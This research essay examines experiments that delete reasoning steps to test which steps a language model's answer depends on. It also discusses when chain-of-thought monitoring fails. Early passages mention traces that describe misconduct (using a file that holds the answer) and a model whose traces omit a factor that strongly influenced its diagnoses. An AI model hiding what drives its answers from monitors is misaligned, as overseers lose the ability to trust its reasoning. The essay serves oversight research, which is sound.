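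To find out whether the file influenced the answer, the experimenter has to remove both sentences together, along with any later text that repeats the number. If the answer then changes, at least one of the removed passages mattered. If it stays the same, the model may have solved the problem itself, or it may still be able to read the file. The sentences deserve attention whether or not the answer depended on them, because they describe misconduct.

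A trace can be necessary for an answer and still leave out something that influenced it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests a difficult medical diagnosis task that the model could not do without its reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnoses, but the model almost never mentioned that influence in its traces. Deletion can test only the steps that a model wrote down, so no combination of deletions would have revealed this influence, which the researchers found by studying the question instead of the trace.

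Causal evidence can also exist without successful monitoring, and vice versa. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran two case studies on three open models. In the first, the models reasoned about security vulnerabilities, and changing their activations showed that certain internal representations influenced the result. But a monitor that could see the reference answer did no better than one that always guessed the more common category. In the second, the prompt contained a hint from an authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A monitor may therefore work well on traces that have no single critical step, and measuring how often it detects the target behaviour would test this.

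## Experiments that delete several steps together

In 2026, two research teams deleted steps cumulatively, checking the answer after each deletion, until they could remove no more without changing it. Both found that a model can give the same answer with much of its trace missing. Their results also contain some evidence about which combinations of deletions change the answer, though neither team set out to study this.

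### Cutting a trace down to a core

Nikankin and colleagues studied five open models: GPT-OSS-20B, three DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo-3-7B-Think. The average trace on HARP and MATH-500 had between 68 and 191 steps, depending on the model and benchmark. They kept only traces that reached the right answer on problems the model usually failed without reasoning.

Next they removed "shortcut steps", which reveal the answer. A step counts as a shortcut if the model can answer from the question and that step alone, if it contains the final boxed answer, or if it is phrased like "So the answer is −21". Models often repeat their answers. In one short trace, GPT-OSS-20B writes −21 eleven times while finding the smallest product of two numbers from the set {−7, −5, −1, 1, 3}.

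Removing all the shortcuts is a joint deletion, and it often broke the answer. On MATH-500, 29% of GPT-OSS-20B's correct traces failed afterwards, as did 48% to 58% of the other models' correct traces. On HARP, 32% failed for GPT-OSS-20B and 57% to 67% for the other models. Nikankin and colleagues dropped these traces from their study, but they are useful here because the shortcut steps in each trace form a breaking set. If at least two of those steps are each enough alone to preserve the answer, then in a monotone trace neither is critical, and the breaking set contains a redundancy set. Many of these redundancy sets probably consist only of repeated statements of the last result.

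From the surviving traces, the researchers took the shortest opening stretch that still gave the answer, which covered between 34% and 64% of the average trace. They then deleted steps from this opening until no further deletion was acceptable. What remained had to meet two thresholds. It had to be sufficient, meaning that at least four of five completions were correct, and it had to score at least 0.8 for attainability:

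attainability(S) = 1 − [PPL(S) − PPL(full trace)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace)].

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. The full trace scores 1 and a bare statement of the answer scores 0. If the full trace had a perplexity of 1.5 and the bare answer had a perplexity of 6.5, a shortened trace could have a perplexity of at most 2.5.

The team deleted steps in three different orders. The first started with the least influential steps, using gradients to measure how strongly each step affects the probabilities of later ones. The second followed Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the steps by importance, and the third was random. The table shows how much of the opening remained, as a range across the five models.

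| Order of deletion | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Least influential first, from activations | 23.0–28.1% | 18.0–30.8% |
| Random | 24.1–32.1% | 21.8–33.4% |
| Least important first, according to Gemini | 31.7–41.4% | 31.4–42.5% |

For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the average trace had 87 steps. About 11 of the roughly 47 steps in its opening were enough, so the other 36 or so could be deleted together.

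Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the activation-based order consistently gives the smallest cores. However, random order gave smaller cores for OLMo on HARP (24.1% against 26.3%) and only slightly larger ones elsewhere. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from checking the answer after each deletion, whatever the order.

### What the core adds to single-step results

The same team also altered one step at a time and left the rest of the trace intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler of the same length, had another model paraphrase it, or replaced its activations with averages from unrelated contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model reached the right answer.

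Together, the two findings are much stronger evidence of redundancy than either alone. Let R be the steps that the search deleted, and let s be a step in the remaining core. Deleting R is safe, because the model still reaches the answer from the core. Suppose that deleting s alone from the full trace is also safe. Deleting R and s together loses the answer, because every step in the core is necessary once R is gone. In a monotone trace, s must then belong to a redundancy set whose other members are all in R. Prior knowledge cannot explain this pattern. The model, the question and the deleted step are the same in both tests, so if the model did not need the trace, deleting s from the core would be safe too.

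We do not know how many core steps this argument covers, because Nikankin and colleagues give no figures for the single-step tests. The core is only 18% to 31% of the opening, so even if every core step were critical, most single deletions would still have no effect. It is also unclear whether the shortcut steps were still in the text during these tests. If they were, a statement of the answer could have made up for the loss of any other step. For the same DeepSeek model, Zhai and colleagues found that 0.5% of steps were critical, far below the 12% or so of the trace that forms its core, but their traces did contain answer statements. Repeating single-step deletion on the shortened openings would settle this and take only about 47 tests per trace.

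A step might also have stayed in a core because deleting it made the text too improbable, even though the model still reached the answer. This seems rare, because changing the attainability threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 barely changed the size of the cores. The sufficiency threshold is more of a concern. If deleting a needed step lowers the model's success rate to 60%, the model still gets at least four of five completions right about a third of the time. The search also retries steps it failed to delete earlier, which gives it more chances to delete a needed step by luck, so some cores are probably too small.

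### Routes that the search cannot find

For OLMo, cutting each trace to its opening removes almost two thirds of it. If the discarded part contains a second solution, steps that this solution could have replaced will look necessary. The cut also guarantees that the last sentence of the opening, which the search never tries to delete, looks necessary, because no shorter opening passes both thresholds.

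An easy way to look for a second route to the answer would be to delete the core from the full trace and run the search again. If the remaining steps still gave the answer, the trace would contain two sufficient sets with no step in common.

Comparing the cores from different deletion orders would also reveal substitutable steps, but the paper reports only how large the cores are, not how much they overlap. Some indirect evidence comes from classifiers that the researchers trained to predict from a model's activations whether the random-order search had kept a step. These were right 75% to 83% of the time on a balanced set of steps. If two steps were perfect substitutes and chance decided which one stayed, a classifier could only guess. An accuracy of 75% therefore means that chance decided at most half of the labels in this way, and 83% means at most about a third. So the cores are not arbitrary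 selections from interchangeable steps, although many steps could still have substitutes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse when it had to identify the removable steps by reading the text, with an accuracy of at most 60%. This may be partly because it was instructed to call a step non-removable if any later sentence would lose its logical basis, even if the answer would stay the same. That criterion is closer to identifying the steps the argument uses than the steps the model needs to reach the answer.

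### Minimal cores in shorter traces

Chowdhury and Manocha ran a greedy search on a wider range of tasks, with four models: two DeepSeek models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. Besides three sets of mathematics problems and GSM8K, they used GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They compared each answer with the model's own original answer, right or wrong. By their figures, the search deleted 46% of steps on average, and the model kept its answer in 86% of cases. Averaging over the four models gives these results:

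| Benchmark | Steps deleted | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56% | 93% |
| StrategyQA | 55% | 92% |
| MATH-500 | 47% | 87% |
| AMC 2023 | 46% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42% | 81% |
| AIME 2024 | 40% | 82% |

Chowdhury and Manocha prompted the models for numbered steps, which is the main reason their traces are much shorter than those in the other study. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 12 steps on MATH-500 in their study and 87 in the other. Their results apply more to compact explanations than to long reasoning.

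They also report no baseline in which the model answers without a trace. On every benchmark, GPT-5 had the largest share of removable steps and kept its answer most often. The share of removable steps fell from 58% on easy problems to 34% on hard ones. We would expect both patterns if stronger models can often answer easy questions without any trace. In one published example, a model has to find 2x given that x + 5 = 12. The search keeps two of the trace's four steps, but a model that can solve this without a trace needs none of them.

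In another example, two solutions do substitute for each other. Given a + b = 10 and ab = 21, the model has to find a² + b². It first uses the identity (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² to get 58. It then solves for the two numbers, 3 and 7, and gets 9 + 49 = 58. The search keeps the first solution and discards the second as redundant, but it could equally have kept the second and discarded the first.

The search deletes a larger share of the trace when the steps are smaller, but the model then keeps its answer slightly less often: 90% of the time when each step is a paragraph, 88% when it is a numbered item and 86% when it is a sentence. This may be because smaller steps give the search more chances to accept a harmful deletion by luck.

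### Why retention is below 100%

Only 86% of the cores give the original answer, which is odd because all of them should. The search deletes a step only if the answer stays the same without it, and Chowdhury and Manocha prove that the remaining steps must therefore still give the original answer.

The most likely cause is random variation. If a model's answer to the same text varies between runs, a shortened trace can pass during the search and fail a retest. A search that tries dozens of deletions and keeps the successful ones will keep some that passed by chance. Two other results fit this explanation. Retention rose from 88% to 91% when the researchers required the probabilities of all the candidate answers to stay close to their original values, and to 93% under a tighter limit. A stricter criterion should exclude borderline cases. Retention was also lower on hard problems (69%) than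 on easy ones (91%), and answers to hard problems are usually less stable.

The search and the final measurement may also have used different tests, such as comparing the likelihoods of candidate answers in one and generating an answer in the other. Rerunning the complete traces would show how much of the loss is unrelated to deletion. If complete traces reproduced their original answers only 90% of the time, 86% would be close to the best possible result.

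The examples also suggest that the reported cores may contain steps that no longer mattered to the answer. In the first solution for a² + b², the last step already states that the result is 58, so the search should have been able to delete the two steps before it. Either the search stopped too early or its criterion was stricter than the one described.

### Ranking once or checking after each deletion

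Chowdhury and Manocha also compared three ways of deleting a fixed share of each trace. The first deleted steps at random, the second ranked the steps once by single-step score and deleted the lowest first, and the third was the greedy search, which checks again after each deletion. The table shows how often the model kept its answer on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and StrategyQA.

| Method | 40% of steps deleted | 50% of steps deleted |
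|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Ranked once by single-step score | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Checked again after each deletion | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The gap between 0.47 and 0.70 shows that single-step scores are useful even when deleting one step rarely changes the answer. These scores measure changes in the answer's probability, which can fall slightly while the answer stays the same.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.79 is more relevant to redundancy, because redundancy sets can produce this kind of gap. If two filler steps are added to the worked example, A, B and both fillers all score zero when deleted alone. A method that ranks the steps once and must delete two may therefore delete A and B, which loses the answer. A method that scored the steps again after deleting A would keep B, which is now necessary, and delete a filler instead.

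At the 50% level, the greedy search often deleted fewer steps than the other methods, which probably also accounts for some of the gap. The search stops when it finds no safe deletion, and Chowdhury and Manocha then use the result even if it is short of the target. The average core keeps 54% of the steps. The gap was 8 points on GSM8K and 7 on StrategyQA, where the search could usually delete more than half the steps, and 11 on MATH-500 and 10 on GPQA-Diamond, where it often could not.

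The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the final cores on the same four benchmarks had lost 50% of their steps on average and kept the answer 88% of the time. In the fixed-budget comparison, the same method kept the answer only 79% of the time with a nominal 50% of steps removed. Stopping the search earlier should not lower this rate. The nine-point difference is unexplained, and it is as large as the gap between the two methods.

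Noise could also contribute. Ranking once relies on a single measurement per step, while the greedy search takes new measurements in every round, so it could do better even if no two steps interacted. An experimenter could separate these effects by independently varying whether the search updates the scores after each deletion and whether it rejects deletions that change the answer. The random-order searches by Nikankin and colleagues suggest that rejecting such deletions matters more than ranking the steps well.

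I therefore treat the nine points as weak evidence that substitutes exist, but not as evidence of how common they are. Deleting steps based on a single ranking loses the answer through redundancy only when it happens to remove every step in a redundancy set. A trace could contain many such sets and still yield the answer after the deletions.

Chowdhury and Manocha warn that duplicate steps may "each receive low leave-one-out necessity." This warning also applies to their own finding that the top three steps account for 65% of the positive single-step scores in a trace. That figure is a share of the total, however small the total is. If only five steps in a ten-step trace had positive scores, even tiny ones from noise alone, the top three would hold at least 60% of the total. A high share for a few steps therefore doesn't show that the others contributed little.

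### Does joint deletion just garble the text?

The main objection to all these experiments is that deleting many steps leaves gaps in the text. Pronouns and symbols may refer to deleted sentences, so a model could fail because the remaining text doesn't make sense, even if it never relied on the missing steps.

The objection that deletion makes a trace incoherent matters only when the model no longer gives the right answer. If a model still answers correctly after losing 36 of 47 steps, the remaining steps are sufficient, even if the text is incoherent. But if deleting one more step loses the answer, the cause may be missing information or text that has become unreadable. The objection therefore casts doubt on claims about breaking sets, including redundancy sets.

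After half the steps were deleted at random, models gave their original answers to StrategyQA questions only 55% of the time, when guessing yes or no would achieve 50%. One of the published examples asks whether a person needs a passport to fly from New York to Paris, which these models could surely answer without a trace. If that question is typical, giving a model a damaged trace may be worse than giving it none.

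Matched random deletion is the usual control. The greedy search kept the answer far more often than random deletion did, so the amount of missing text alone does not explain the failures. But a random selection may leave more awkward gaps than a chosen one. A better control would delete the same amount of text from the same positions in the trace and leave as many references to missing text. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* reports a partial version of this control, which removed continuous blocks of equal size. Removing a block from the middle changed the answers less than removing one from the beginning or the end. Each deletion left the remaining text in one or two unbroken pieces, so scattered gaps are unlikely to explain the differences.

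Filler keeps a step's length and position while removing its content. In single-step tests by Nikankin and colleagues, it had much the same effect as deletion. They did not use replacements when intervening on several steps, arguing that these could introduce effects of their own. A trace that repeats "Let me think" in place of several steps is no more natural than one with gaps. Text generated by the model itself reads better, but it can restore the missing information. When *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* replaced a middle block with such text, the perplexity of the original answer fell from 1.54 to 1.52, so the answer became slightly more probable. This shows that the original wording was unnecessary, but the new text may have supplied the same results.

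Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters. If the answer survives paraphrasing every step in a set but not deleting the whole set, it is more likely to depend on the content of those steps. However, paraphrasing leaves no gaps in the trace, so it can't show how the gaps left by deletion affect the answer. It can also do damage itself, as von Recum and colleagues found when they paraphrased everything a model had written so far.

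A limit on perplexity is useful but easy to misapply. Nikankin and colleagues use one to decide which shortened traces to accept. To defend a breaking set, an experimenter would have to apply the limit to the text that fails and show that the model assigns it about the same probability as similar texts that succeed. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a long trace can pass even if one sentence makes no sense.

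*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), a study of question answering from documents, includes several controls that would also work in deletion experiments. The model receives a random half of the steps, an unrelated trace, a summary of the same length, or no trace. Comparing the unrelated trace with no trace shows how much harm irrelevant text does, which we would need to know to interpret the StrategyQA result.

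Deleting a lot of reasoning does not always hurt performance. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* tested eight models that used software tools over several turns, deleting all the reasoning from earlier turns but keeping the actions and their results. The change in success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, depending on the model. One model's success rate held steady no matter how much of the earlier reasoning was deleted. However, the models could still read their earlier actions and the results, which may have replaced the missing reasoning.

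The most convincing control is to put steps back. Suppose the model no longer reaches the answer when steps A and B are both deleted. If restoring either one brings the answer back, but restoring an unrelated step of the same length does not, a general lack of coherence is a poor explanation for the failure.

### A direct test for redundancy sets

No published study seems to have tested every pair of steps in a real reasoning trace or listed the trace's redundancy sets. Kang and colleagues came closest by altering both copies of a number, but they used simple additions in a fixed format and knew in advance where the copies were. Wei and colleagues deleted random pairs, but only to fit a model that gives each step a separate contribution. In a preliminary extension to reasoning steps, *ICE* (2026) proposes deleting or keeping random subsets and comparing them with random baselines. This measures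 how fragile a trace is overall, but averaging over subsets hides which steps can replace each other.

Results from deleting one step at a time can't substitute for deleting several together. Basu and Chakraborty try to use single-step results to infer how many independent routes a model has to its answer. They reason that if each of k routes is sufficient, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so a necessity of 37% suggests about three routes. But if one of three routes is disrupted, the other two still give the answer, so necessity should be zero, as it should for any k greater than one.

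A direct test could start from the cores that researchers have already found. For a core step s that is safe to delete alone, we know that deleting s together with the discarded steps R loses the answer. The experimenter can shrink this large breaking set by putting steps back:

```
D = R together with s
for each step r in R:
    put r back into the text
    if the answer is still lost:
        remove r from D
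    otherwise:
        delete r from the text again
return D
```

In a monotone trace, the result is a minimal breaking set. It must contain s, because deleting any part of R alone is safe, and at least one other step, because s is not critical, so it is a redundancy set. With 36 discarded steps and 11 core steps, the procedure takes about 400 tests per trace, compared with 1,081 for testing every pair of the 47 steps, and it can find sets of any size. Repeating the procedure in a different order may reveal other sets that contain the same core step.

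The experimenter should run the search once with the answer statements and once without them. The first run would mostly turn up repeated statements of the answer, and the second would show whether the model also has substitutes for its intermediate results. The experiment should use only problems that the model almost never solves without a trace, and a control with nothing deleted should show that the model's answer is stable.

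Each redundancy set then needs confirmation with fresh completions, to weed out chance failures. The controls should separate substitution from damage to the text:

| Test of a candidate pair | If the steps are substitutes | If gaps in the text are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Delete either step alone | no change | usually no change |
| Delete both | answer lost | answer lost |
| Delete two unrelated steps that leave similar gaps | usually no change | answer often lost |
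| Delete both, then restore either one | answer returns | answer may return |
| Delete both and an unrelated step, then restore only the unrelated one | answer still lost | answer may return |
| Delete both, then state the missing result in a separate sentence | answer returns | answer often still lost |

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long texts, removed two components of a model's activations, separately and together, and compared each removal with that of an unrelated component. One component carried information the model had retrieved, and the other carried its answer. Removing the first did less additional harm when the second was already gone, as expected of two stages in one process. If two components are substitutes, removing one should do more additional harm when the other is gone. The same analysis could be applied to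 reasoning steps by measuring how much deleting one candidate step changes the harm from deleting the other, then subtracting the same measure for matched unrelated steps.

The method also needs a test with a known answer. An experimenter could take a trace with a critical step, add a paraphrase of that step, and check that the search identifies the two as a redundancy set. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a similar check on text classifiers, using planted words with a known relation to the correct label. An index of pairwise interactions based on Shapley values recovered these relations with an F1 score of 0.90, while a Bayesian method scored 0.30. A failure to find redundancy could therefore easily result from the analysis method.

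A first version of this experiment could reuse the traces that Nikankin and colleagues generated and released, along with their labels for the steps they kept and removed.
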